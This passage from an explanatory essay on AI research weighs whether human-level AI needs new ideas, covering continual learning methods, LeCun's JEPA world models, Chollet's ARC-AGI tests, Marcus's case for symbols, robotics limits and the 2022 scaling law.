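The penalty works like a spring on each weight, with a stiffer spring where A is more sensitive. For example, a network might have just two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both equal 1 after training on A. A is very sensitive to w₁ (F = 100) and barely sensitive to w₂ (F = 1). The error on B is (w₁ + w₂ − 4)², so it is lowest when the weights add up to 4. Ordinary training moves both weights to 2, which raises the error on A by about 50. With λ = 0.02, elastic weight consolidation moves them to about 1.02 and 2.96. This is almost as good for B, and the error on A rises by only about 2.

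If the springs were equally stiff, holding w₁ that close to 1 would mean holding w₂ there too, and the network would barely learn B.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested elastic weight consolidation on images of handwritten digits. They made each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same random way, so it was as hard as the original but needed a different solution. Earlier methods had coped with at most two such shuffles. With this method, a network learned many in sequence, and its error rate grew only modestly. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiment and also found much less forgetting, though the network was slightly worse at learning new tasks.

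The other test used sets of ten Atari video games, which one network played in turn. Each game was worth up to 1 point, with the full point given for playing at human level or better, so the maximum was 10. The total stayed below 1 with ordinary training because the network never retained the ability to play more than one game, but with the penalty it learned to play several.

An office is a harder setting than either experiment. In the Atari test, the program played the games in blocks, recalculated F whenever it switched games, and had a separate component to recognize which game it was playing. Warranty claims don't come in blocks. The springs also accumulate, so a network that protects everything it has learned becomes less and less able to learn anything new.

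### Loss of plasticity

Besides forgetting what it has learned, a network can gradually lose the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity. Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a result, and many common types of unit output zero whenever the sum is negative. If training changes a unit's weights so much that the sum is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Its weights then no longer affect the error, so training stops changing them and the unit stays stuck at zero. Other units become near-copies of one another. The network has as many units as before, but fewer of them are useful for learning something new.

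To measure this, Dohare and colleagues made a long series of equally difficult tasks from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two types of thing apart, such as cats and houses, after training on 1,200 images. The networks classified up to 88% of images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers.

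Another experiment trained a network on five types of image, then added five more at a time until there were 100. The network kept access to all its old images, so forgetting couldn't explain a decline in accuracy. Earlier training helped at first but began to hurt after 40 types, and by the end the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same images.

The most dramatic failure was in a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues trained it with PPO, a standard algorithm that developers have also used to train language models on human feedback. Although the floor never changed, the robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it was failing at every attempt.

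Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adjusts the weights in the usual way but also replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on:

1. For each unit, keep a running average of its usefulness, *u*. At each step, u becomes 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where *h* is the unit's output and the *w* are its outgoing weights.
2. Occasionally pick the unit with the lowest *u*, ignoring units that are too new to judge.
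3. Give it fresh random incoming weights, as at the start of training.
4. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does.

In the 100-type experiment, this method replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates and completely removed the loss of plasticity. On the pairs of photographs, it outperformed every other method over 5,000 tasks. When the researchers combined the method with a small penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps. That penalty, which was already a familiar technique, also helped a lot on its own in several experiments.

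It is unclear whether large language models lose plasticity as badly. Dohare and colleagues say a systematic study on them would have cost far too much. They also found that larger networks lost less plasticity in a version of the digit test, though even the largest lost some, and that the loss may not appear at all over a small number of tasks. Developers already put a model through several stages of training without ruining it, but that doesn't show that a model could withstand six months of constant updates in one workplace.

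The two failures need opposite remedies. Elastic weight consolidation protects old skills by making a network's weights harder to change, while continual backpropagation keeps the network able to change so that it can learn new ones. A model that learned during use would need to do both, on a stream of experience with no labels marking where one task ends and the next begins.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

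*Nested Learning* tries to get around this by having parts of a network learn at different speeds. Behrouz and colleagues describe an ordinary transformer as having two extremes, with attention layers that respond to every new token and layers of general knowledge that never change after training. Their design, Hope, replaces each of these knowledge layers with a chain of blocks. Blocks that update often adapt quickly but also forget quickly, while those that update rarely keep what they have learned. If a fast block forgets something useful, a slower one may still have it and help restore it.

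| What Behrouz and colleagues tested | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories of text, such as types of banking query | Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights, adapted with 15 billion tokens | More accurate than elastic weight consolidation and than examples in the context window |
| Learning Manchu and then Kalamang, and translating both into English | Two languages in sequence | With three extra levels of memory, nearly as good as an ordinary model learning one language at a time |
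| General language and common-sense questions | Trained from scratch, 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens | Average score of 58.0, against 53.4 for a transformer |

The language experiment is the most relevant to the new employee. An ordinary model with both languages in its context did much worse than with only one, and fell back on what it knew from its original training. Hope largely avoided this. But an employee learns far more than the equivalent of two languages over a career, and a model with 8 billion weights is small by current standards. Transformers also remained better at looking up details in a text they had just read. On one such test the transformer scored 67.3 and Hope 41.9, a difference that would matter a great deal to somebody checking claim files.

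Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that trains on next-token prediction as it reads a document, which compresses the document into its weights. Earlier training sets the starting weights so that this works well. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the model ran 2.7 times faster than a transformer with full attention.

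Test-time training lets a model read long documents with less compute, but that isn't the same as learning a job. Behrouz and colleagues classify it as a form of learning within the context, because the model normally loses what it learned when the context ends. A developer could save the altered weights and use them the next day, but would then have to deal with forgetting and loss of plasticity again.

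Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026, is closer to lasting memory. A second network immediately converts a document into a small set of extra weights that attach to the frozen model. A company could keep these weights indefinitely. The method still doesn't select which experiences are worth learning from, or combine thousands of them into better judgement.

### Sutton and Javed's case for learning all the time

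Richard Sutton, who helped develop the mathematics of options and was one of Dohare's co-authors, thinks researchers frame the question wrongly. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that until recently nobody would have needed the phrase "continual learning", because all learning is continual. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from people.

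Their main argument is the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator. Everything an agent believes is therefore an approximation, and the agent has to keep updating its beliefs because an approximation that was good enough last month may not suit what it faces today. They also call synthetic data, meaning machine-generated training data, "a big mistake" because a simulator leaves out most of the world, and generating more data from it won't add what is missing.

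The hypothesis is very plausible, but it doesn't tell us how often the weights need to change. A weather forecaster has to update her forecast every hour but rarely has to revise her understanding of physics. If a model can keep up with daily changes through its context, new weights every few months might be enough.

Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This goes well beyond the 2024 experiments, which were about loss of plasticity. In the experiment with 100 types of image, the network could still train on all its old data. Resetting only the least useful units avoids some damage, but ordinary training on new data can still overwrite the useful ones. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. If it succeeded, that would be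 very strong evidence for his view.

### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, makes a narrower case. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also forecasts a sudden jump in capability, is arguing against the hope that a model can become a continual learner by copying people who are continual learners. His steps are roughly these:

1. A real continual learner has a rule that permanently changes its weights, and it becomes more competent the longer it runs. Human brains do this, and so did the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that taught itself to play Atari games.
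2. Suppose a transformer watches a deep Q-network go from random moves to skilled play, and learns to predict its next move. Then somebody freezes the transformer's weights.
3. The frozen transformer may copy play it has already seen. To copy the *learning* that comes next, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only the temporary values it computes as it runs.
4. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program could find the deep Q-network's learning rule and run it. A transformer can only settle on something a transformer with fixed weights can compute, and Byrnes doubts that this includes another large learning algorithm running for millions of steps.
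5. The only practical way to find out where such an algorithm ends up is to run it, with real changes to real weights.

*Conclusion:* anyone who wants true continual learning has to build a learning algorithm for it, and can't get one from imitation.

Byrnes accepts that a frozen transformer might imitate a small number of weight updates, so the dispute is over long stretches of learning. He doesn't claim that language models can never become superintelligent, and he gives no proof of step 4. A frozen network can certainly learn a little. One reader trained a small network to imitate a rule for choosing between slot machines over 50 turns, and found that it kept learning until the 100th. But 100 turns is far shorter than a career, and the network was recurrent, so it carried a memory forward in a way that ordinary transformers don't.

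Current models learn by reinforcement as well as imitation. As tasks get longer, reinforcement learning increasingly rewards models for working something out early and using it later. This could teach models to take much better notes, even though the notes stay outside their weights.

Byrnes thinks no notes would be good enough. He imagines a model trained on nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, then given several textbooks on it in context and asked to extend the subject. He predicts that it would fail, because eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices, and the model has only a limited number of layers to work through this each time it produces a token. A student has the same trouble in her first week, but by the tenth her brain has changed and the early chapters are easy.

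A reader replied that a model can write down what it has understood so far and start from there. Byrnes answered that these notes are just another page of textbook, which the model must again read with unchanged weights. Writing does give a model more steps of computation, as in reasoning models. An experiment could test whether a model can write an explanation that makes the next idea easy enough to grasp, but Byrnes says nobody has run it.

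### Would notes and retraining be enough at work?

Many researchers think the practical problem is much smaller than this. A model already knows far more than any new employee, so it has less to learn. It can keep recent events in its context and take notes on older ones, and developers can include the lessons in the next model a few months later. Another reader of Byrnes's post estimates that 10 million tokens would hold about a year of speech from someone who talks as much as a teacher.

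As a test, suppose a bakery tells the refrigerator company that a cabinet is too warm. The error code suggests a failed compressor, and the installer wants to replace it. The employee, now six months into the job, suspects that flour has blocked the condenser, because she has seen this at several bakeries and knows that this installer rarely checks for it. She asks for a photograph of the condenser before approving an expensive part.

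If each of the 2,500 claims takes 4,000 tokens, the whole history is 10 million tokens. Even a long context window of 1 million tokens would hold only a tenth of that, so software would have to find the relevant claims. A search for "bakery" could miss old files that say only "retail premises", and the model may then never see the pattern.

*Written memory.* After the third such case, the model could write itself a note to ask bakeries for a photograph of the condenser. It would first need to learn that the replaced compressors were fine, which the company may discover weeks later. That finding must also be linked to the original claim, which ordinary software can do.

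The developer's next model won't be trained on the company's private claims unless the company shares them. The company could instead retrain its own copy on all 2,500 files, using replay or elastic weight consolidation to limit forgetting, and check the copy before using it.

A well-designed system would probably handle the bakery case, because the model's training already covers flour, condensers and careless installers, and the lesson fits in one sentence. It would have more trouble with 400 notes, some contradictory and many with exceptions that depend on other notes. The model would have to work out again for each claim which notes matter, whereas the employee doesn't reread her whole history each time. Byrnes similarly says that models fail more often on software companies' private code when it is peculiar and has many interdependent parts.

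He also responds to the evidence from METR's long software tasks, which models completed with fixed weights. He argues that someone who had read 2 billion lines of code could do an eight-hour task without learning anything new. If he is right, METR's results show how much a model can do with what it already knows, but are weak evidence of how well it would do over six months in an unfamiliar job.

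In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that companies have been slow to adopt AI because the models lack abilities people have. He rejects the explanation that businesses are always slow to adopt technology, and endorses Byrnes's observation that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once. The inference is fair, but continual learning is only one of the things the models may lack. Immigrants can also walk around a factory, and an employer can hold them responsible for mistakes.

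Under the C_old test, continual learning is a missing breakthrough only for work where frozen weights, notes and periodic retraining would fail at any feasible scale. Those methods will probably be good enough for warranty claims, so better ones would count as a valuable refinement. The case for a missing idea is much stronger for work that builds new concepts on other new concepts for years, such as founding a science.

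### A measurement that would separate the two views

Most existing tests wouldn't settle the question. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) argues that the field has focused too much on teaching classifiers new categories, and that methods that do this well often fail on other tasks. Several of the tests used to evaluate Hope were of this type.

A better test would give a model and a group of new employees the same job for six months. The model could keep notes and search old files, but its weights would change only when the developer normally retrains it. Every month, both would take a fresh set of cases, hard enough that neither came close to full marks. If M(t) is the model's score after *t* months and H(t) is the employees' average, then

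R(t) = [M(t) − M(0)] / [H(t) − H(0)]

is the model's improvement as a share of theirs. Suppose the employees go from 50 to 80. If the model goes from 60 to 84, R is 0.8. If it goes from 60 to 66, R is only 0.2, even though it started ahead. Comparing improvement matters because a model can begin with an excellent score and learn nothing about the job.

The experimenters should run this on two jobs, one like warranty claims and one full of concepts absent from the training data, such as a large private codebase or a newly invented branch of mathematics. They should also retest old skills, and remove the notes at the end to see how much of the improvement came from them. Someone who thinks notes and retraining are enough should expect R to stay near 1 in both jobs. Byrnes should expect R to fall month by month in the unfamiliar job, as each lesson comes to depend on more of the earlier ones.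 If R were low even for warranty claims, Sutton and Javed's case would look much stronger.

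## Does human-level AI need a different way of modelling the world?

A model that kept learning after deployment might still represent the world badly, or need too many examples to learn anything new. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a usable model of the physical world. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks these models learn unfamiliar skills inefficiently. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks they need explicit symbols and rules. All three have argued that scale alone won't fix these problems.

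### LeCun's case for world models

A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change. In AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026), LeCun says it enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". A robot with a good world model could predict that pulling the bottom tin out of a stack would make the stack collapse, and take the top tin instead. LeCun doubts that scaling up text prediction will ever produce this ability, and Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that LeCun considers language models a dead end.

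His best argument starts from why language models work. Text can be split into tokens from a limited set, so a model can give a probability to every token that might come next, and training raises the probability of the one that actually does. Video is much harder to treat this way because even a small frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains almost 200,000 colour values, so no model can list the possible next frames. Much of the detail is also unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), a statement from the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, argues that generative methods work poorly on such data for this reason.

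LeCun's alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version for video that Meta built while LeCun worked there. It trains like this:

1. A program cuts a video clip into patches and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into a representation, which is a long list of numbers.
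3. A second network, the predictor, receives this representation and the positions of the hidden patches. It predicts the representation of what is missing.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the full clip, which gives the correct representation of the hidden patches.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference between the two.

In symbols, the error is

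|P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)|,

where x is the visible part of the clip, m the positions of the hidden patches, y the full clip, E the encoder, Ē its slow copy and P the predictor. The system never has to produce a pixel or a word. If a ball rolls past a tree, the encoder can keep the ball's path and drop the leaves.

That freedom means the encoder can give every clip the same representation, in which case the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. V-JEPA 2 avoids this collapse by using the slow copy, which training doesn't adjust directly. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty to the error, and this penalty grows as the representations depart from a bell-shaped distribution.

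An encoder can also discard details that matter. It might leave out a hairline crack in a cup because the crack is hard to predict, even though it matters to a robot about to pour tea. A planner that works only with the encoder's representations can't take account of anything the encoder has left out.

### What these systems have done so far

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on over 1 million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of its movements. This predictor predicts the next representation from the current one and a proposed movement.

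To control the arm, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The system tries 800 random movements in its predictor, keeps the ones whose predicted results come closest to the representation of the goal, and samples new movements around them. After ten rounds the arm makes the resulting movement, the camera takes another picture, and the process starts again.

Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared the results with those of Octo, a robot model that learned by copying demonstrations.

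| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with the robot predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Planning took 16 seconds per movement. Cosmos, a model that generates video of the predicted result, took 4 minutes even with a tenth as many samples, and failed every pick-and-place attempt.

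These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, but the system looked only one movement ahead, and each movement covered at most about 13 cm. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, so people did the part of planning that Russell called the most important missing step. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked well.

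Later systems are faster or more accurate. LeWorldModel has only 15 million weights, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders. Its tests were simple simulations, such as pushing a block into place. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) adds touch data. It successfully grasped and lifted an object in 43 of 50 scenes, compared with 27 for a newer version of V-JEPA 2. *JEPA-ICL* (2026) describes a robot system that watches a video of a person doing a task and then attempts it. The system succeeded 81% of the time on tasks from its training, 6.5 percentage points more than GR00T-N1.6, a rival model that received a written caption instead of a video.

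AMI Labs itself has shown very little. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out that it had no product or research result. Co-founder Michael Rabbat later told a conference that the company was still doing research, and Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports that it has no plans to announce products or dates. LeWorldModel lists LeCun as an author, but under his university affiliation. This silence is weak evidence either way, since the company is less than a year old and its chief executive said from the start that it would begin with fundamental research.

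### Watching, acting and asking "what if?"

A system that only watches can't generally learn what its own actions would do. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, bases part of his case against scaling on this standard result about cause and effect. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. Someone who had only watched barometers and weather couldn't rule out that it would.

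This is a problem for learning from video alone, and it is why V-JEPA 2 needed recordings of the robot's movements. It is less of a problem for current language models, because their training text describes a vast number of experiments, and as agents they can run a program, change one line and compare the results.

In *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), Randall Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku prove that even records of actions and results are not enough to answer some questions. Suppose a boat heads north for 10 metres and an unseen current pushes it 3 metres east. A world model trained only on what actually happened can't by itself predict where the boat would have ended up if it had headed east, however large the model is, because it has no information about that particular current.

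Their remedy is to add the difference between the model's two predictions to the observed result. The model predicts 10 metres north for the first heading and 10 metres east for the second. The boat took the first heading and finished 10 metres north and 3 metres east, so the estimate for the second heading is 13 metres east. In four simulators, this raised the share of variation that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%, with no retraining. It works over short periods when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, and it can fail when something changes abruptly.

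The theorem counts against the hope that data and capacity will solve everything, but it also applies to LeCun's own kind of model. The remedy is a single line of arithmetic that a language model could write into a program, so this case required much less than a new architecture.

### How well have LeCun's predictions held up?

In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Even a "GPT-5000" would fail, he said, because no text explains it. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering that the object moves. People rarely state this fact directly, but plenty of text makes sense only if it is true.

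There is also direct evidence that predicting a sequence can produce a model of the world behind it. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal values. When they altered those values, the network predicted moves that fit the board the new values represented. Othello is a small game with exact rules, so this doesn't show that text can teach a model how a wet plate slips.

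LeCun has also argued that errors make long answers hopeless. If each token has an independent chance *e* of ruining the answer, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001 and n = 10,000, that is about 1 in 22,000. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but reasoning models produce correct answers after very long working because they can notice a mistake and go back. World models have a similar difficulty, since Assran and colleagues found that the models' predictions got worse the further ahead they looked.

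LeCun's broader claim that scaling language models won't reach human level is still open. Leading developers have added reinforcement learning, images and tools, so nobody has tested how far scaling on text alone can go. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports a new claim by LeCun and Balestriero that a small model can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the small model could do the language model's work.

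Someone can also accept that world models are necessary and reject JEPA. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer that generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes, and the company says the model keeps improving with more compute. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model predicts an internal representation and then turns it back into video that people can check against reality. If generative models like these become good enough for planning, LeCun will have been right that AI needs a world model but wrong about how to build one.

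### Fifty hours at the wheel

Critics of scaling often point out how little practice people need. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer had to log 50 supervised hours to get a driving licence in Florida. Waymo's driving system, by contrast, has covered more than 200 million real miles, plus billions in simulation.

A learner who practices for 50 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour drives 1,500 miles. The real miles alone are about 130,000 times that, and including the simulated miles would raise the ratio to well above a million.

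But by 16 the learner has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours and has learned how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and how to read a sign. She has probably spent hundreds of those hours in a car. Waymo's 200 million miles take about 6.7 million hours at the same speed, so if her whole waking life counts as training, the ratio of Waymo's hours to hers falls to about 75. She also inherits a visual system that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how to convert that into hours of training.

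The Waymo figure also has a problem, because it measures how far the cars have driven, much of it with passengers, rather than how much driving the system needed to reach a new driver's standard. Waymo also needs to know how its cars behave in very rare situations, which a teenager may never meet before passing her test.

V-JEPA 2 is a fairer comparison in one respect, because its general learning is separate from its practice. It was trained on more than a million hours of video, about eleven times as many hours as the learner had been awake in her life, and then needed 62 hours of robot data to learn to move cups and boxes, with mixed success. The learner took a similar amount of practice, 50 hours, to drive through traffic. General experience can clearly reduce the practice a machine needs, but it still seems to help people much more.

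### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) builds this concern into a definition. Intelligence, he argues, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and its experience. A simplified version of his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)].

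On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. If one program learns to play a new board game well after 20 games and another needs 20 million, the first is far more intelligent, even if both end up equally good. A program whose designer wrote the winning strategy into it shows little intelligence, even if it needs no practice. A language model might be excellent at thousands of tasks because it was trained on so much data, and still be bad at learning a new one.

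Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use only knowledge that young children have, such as counting and recognizing objects, so that nobody gains much from having read more.

| Test | Early scores | Later scores |
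|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20%, the best entry in a 2020 competition | 98%, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 0% for plain language models, below 10% for reasoning models | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2%, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026); 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026, standard harness) |

For years, results on ARC-AGI-1 seemed to support Chollet's view. In mid-2024, GPT-4o scored only about 5%, and the organizers of a new prize for solving the benchmark announced that progress had stalled and new ideas were necessary. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. It had trained on most of the public practice puzzles, which helped, but the test puzzles were new.

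This refuted Chollet if reasoning models count as a refinement, because the test then didn't need a conceptual breakthrough. But if they count as a breakthrough, he was right that one was missing, and it arrived six months after the prize opened.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score also depends on how many actions this takes. People can solve all the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, gives two results for Astra. Each used a different harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its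 context.

Only the first figure is comparable with the 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but the second suggests that many of Astra's remaining failures came from losing track of what it had seen, which better software could fix. If people designed those features with such games in mind, though, some of the help would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's formula.

His prediction that these tests would resist existing methods has failed, and systems have beaten each test faster than the one before. The definition has held up better. The tests measure how well a system handles a new task, but not the enormous amount of experience it brings. A model trained on trillions of words could score 100% and still rate poorly on the formula. An employer who wants it to learn a new job may not care, since she doesn't pay for the training again each time. She would care if the job were unlike anything in that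 training, and no set of small games can show that it isn't.

### Marcus's case for symbols

In this debate, a symbol is something like the *x* in algebra, and a rule that uses it works for whatever *x* stands for. "If x is a parent of y, and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z" holds for any three people. A neural network learns the pattern from examples, and may be less reliable with unfamiliar names or longer chains of relations. Marcus argues that reliable reasoning needs explicit rules like this one, and a lasting memory for storing and comparing facts.

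A neurosymbolic system combines the two. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, is a good example:

1. A symbolic program deduces everything it can from the facts of a geometry problem.
2. If that doesn't prove the result, a language model suggests adding something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side.
3. The symbolic program deduces what follows from the addition, and the cycle repeats.

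Of 30 Olympiad problems, the symbolic program solved 14 by itself and 25 with the network's suggestions. The network can make bad guesses without making the proof wrong, because the symbolic program checks every step.

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, written when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, Marcus put the chance that AI needed a paradigm shift at 90%, and the chance that symbol manipulation would have to be part of it at 80%. He said it would count as a shift to use a language model as one component of a larger system with a memory that could store and retrieve symbolic statements.

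By that standard, a language model that writes and runs code is already neurosymbolic. Python has variables and exact rules, and a program can keep facts in a database and compare them. Marcus can fairly claim some credit, since developers added such tools instead of relying only on larger networks.

His stronger claim is that the reasoning itself needs symbols. Code-writing models are much weaker evidence for this, because the network still does most of the reasoning. If the network misreads the problem, it will write code for the wrong calculation, and Python will run that code as written.

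At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind entered a system that relied on AlphaGeometry 2 and formal proofs in Lean. It scored 28 out of 42, after people had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, the company's language model scored 35 while working entirely in ordinary language. The later model also had a year of other improvements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the formal tools. But its score is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks need a separate symbolic engine for long, exact arguments.

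*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which already have rigorous abstractions. For medicine or law, it proposes that people first build explicit maps of concepts and the relationships between them, then use these maps to train small specialist models.

The pattern they describe has another possible explanation, since answers in mathematics and code can also be checked, which suits reinforcement learning. Sales calls could help separate the two explanations, because their results are easy to count but selling has no formal theory. If training on those results made models much better at planning a difficult sale, the lack of symbols would look less important.

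Marcus once promised to admit he was wrong if a model exactly like GPT-3, only bigger, could understand whole novels and films. Current models can discuss novels in detail, but they don't meet his condition because they are not just bigger versions of GPT-3. They also don't meet his demand for reliable reasoning, since they confidently make mistakes that a simple rule would prevent. But models already use symbolic tools, so making their reasoning reliable looks more like an engineering problem than one that needs a new idea.

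### Robots are the hardest case for present methods

Defenders of present methods have the most difficulty explaining the limits of robots. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told AP that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug, which involves geometry, the movement of the hand and physical contact with the cup. Models that can prove new theorems have not led to a robot that can make dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen.

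Success in simulation is weak evidence about this. JEPA-ICL averaged 97.6% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) reports that its own system and π0.5, a 2025 robot model that builds on a language model, each succeeded about 50% of the time at picking up a banana with a real arm. Each had only ten attempts, so the figures are rough. After missing a grasp, π0.5 didn't try again, because none of its demonstrations included a second try.

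Defenders can reply that robots mainly lack data. The internet contains trillions of words but hardly any records of the forces and movements in a person's hands. Some evidence supports this. VLA-JEPA had watched videos of people grasping repeatedly, and it handled missed grasps differently. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) found that adding V-JEPA 2's representations to a robot model built on a language model let it beat the original with one-fifth of the real-world training examples. That reduction is useful, but it came from combining LeCun's method with a language model, and it could easily be a refinement rather than a breakthrough. According to Inc. Russia, the company Odyssey claims that its generative world model controlled robot arms after a few dozen hours of demonstrations and recovered from failed grasps it had never seen. If independent tests confirm that, JEPA will look less necessary.

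Waymo has shown that existing methods can master one difficult physical skill, given enough experience. Human-level AI has to learn *any* such skill quickly, and nobody can collect the equivalent of 200 million miles of driving for plumbing, nursing and roof repair. Present methods can do this only if practice at some physical tasks greatly reduces the practice needed for the rest. A fair test would train a robot on a thousand household and workshop tasks, then give it a trade it had never seen and the same few weeks of instruction as an apprentice. If the practice it needed fell steadily as the number of earlier tasks grew, more data would probably be enough. If it stayed about the same, LeCun's claim that something structural is missing would be much harder to dismiss.

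## Could more data and compute be enough?

Many researchers answer the objections of Russell, LeCun and Marcus with a bet that the missing abilities will appear as developers train larger models on more data. This bet, the scaling hypothesis, combines two claims:

- *Continuation:* more weights, data and compute will keep improving the system by a predictable amount.
- *Sufficiency:* the improvements will add up to human-level AI at a scale somebody can afford. In the notation used earlier, C_old ≤ C_max for every ability that human-level AI requires.

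Sarma and colleagues separate the two, since a trend can continue without ever leading to human-level AI. Kriuk's *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a self-published book critical of scaling, describes the boldest form of the sufficiency claim. In this version, the statistical patterns in large and varied datasets already contain the structure of general intelligence, and a big enough model will extract it.

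### The scaling law of 2022

The best evidence for continuation is a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 language models, the largest with 16 billion weights, and fitted this to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **L** is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token, the error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
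- **N** is the number of weights, and **D** is the number of tokens in the training text.
- **E** is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue.
- **A/N^α** is the extra error that comes from the network's limited size.
- **B/D^β** is the extra error that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
- **A**, **B**, **α** and **β** are constants fitted to the experiments.

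Training a network with N weights on D tokens of text takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger network and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger network. Their exponents imply that a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier team went wrong by extrapolating from the early part of training runs, which favoured large models trained for a short time.

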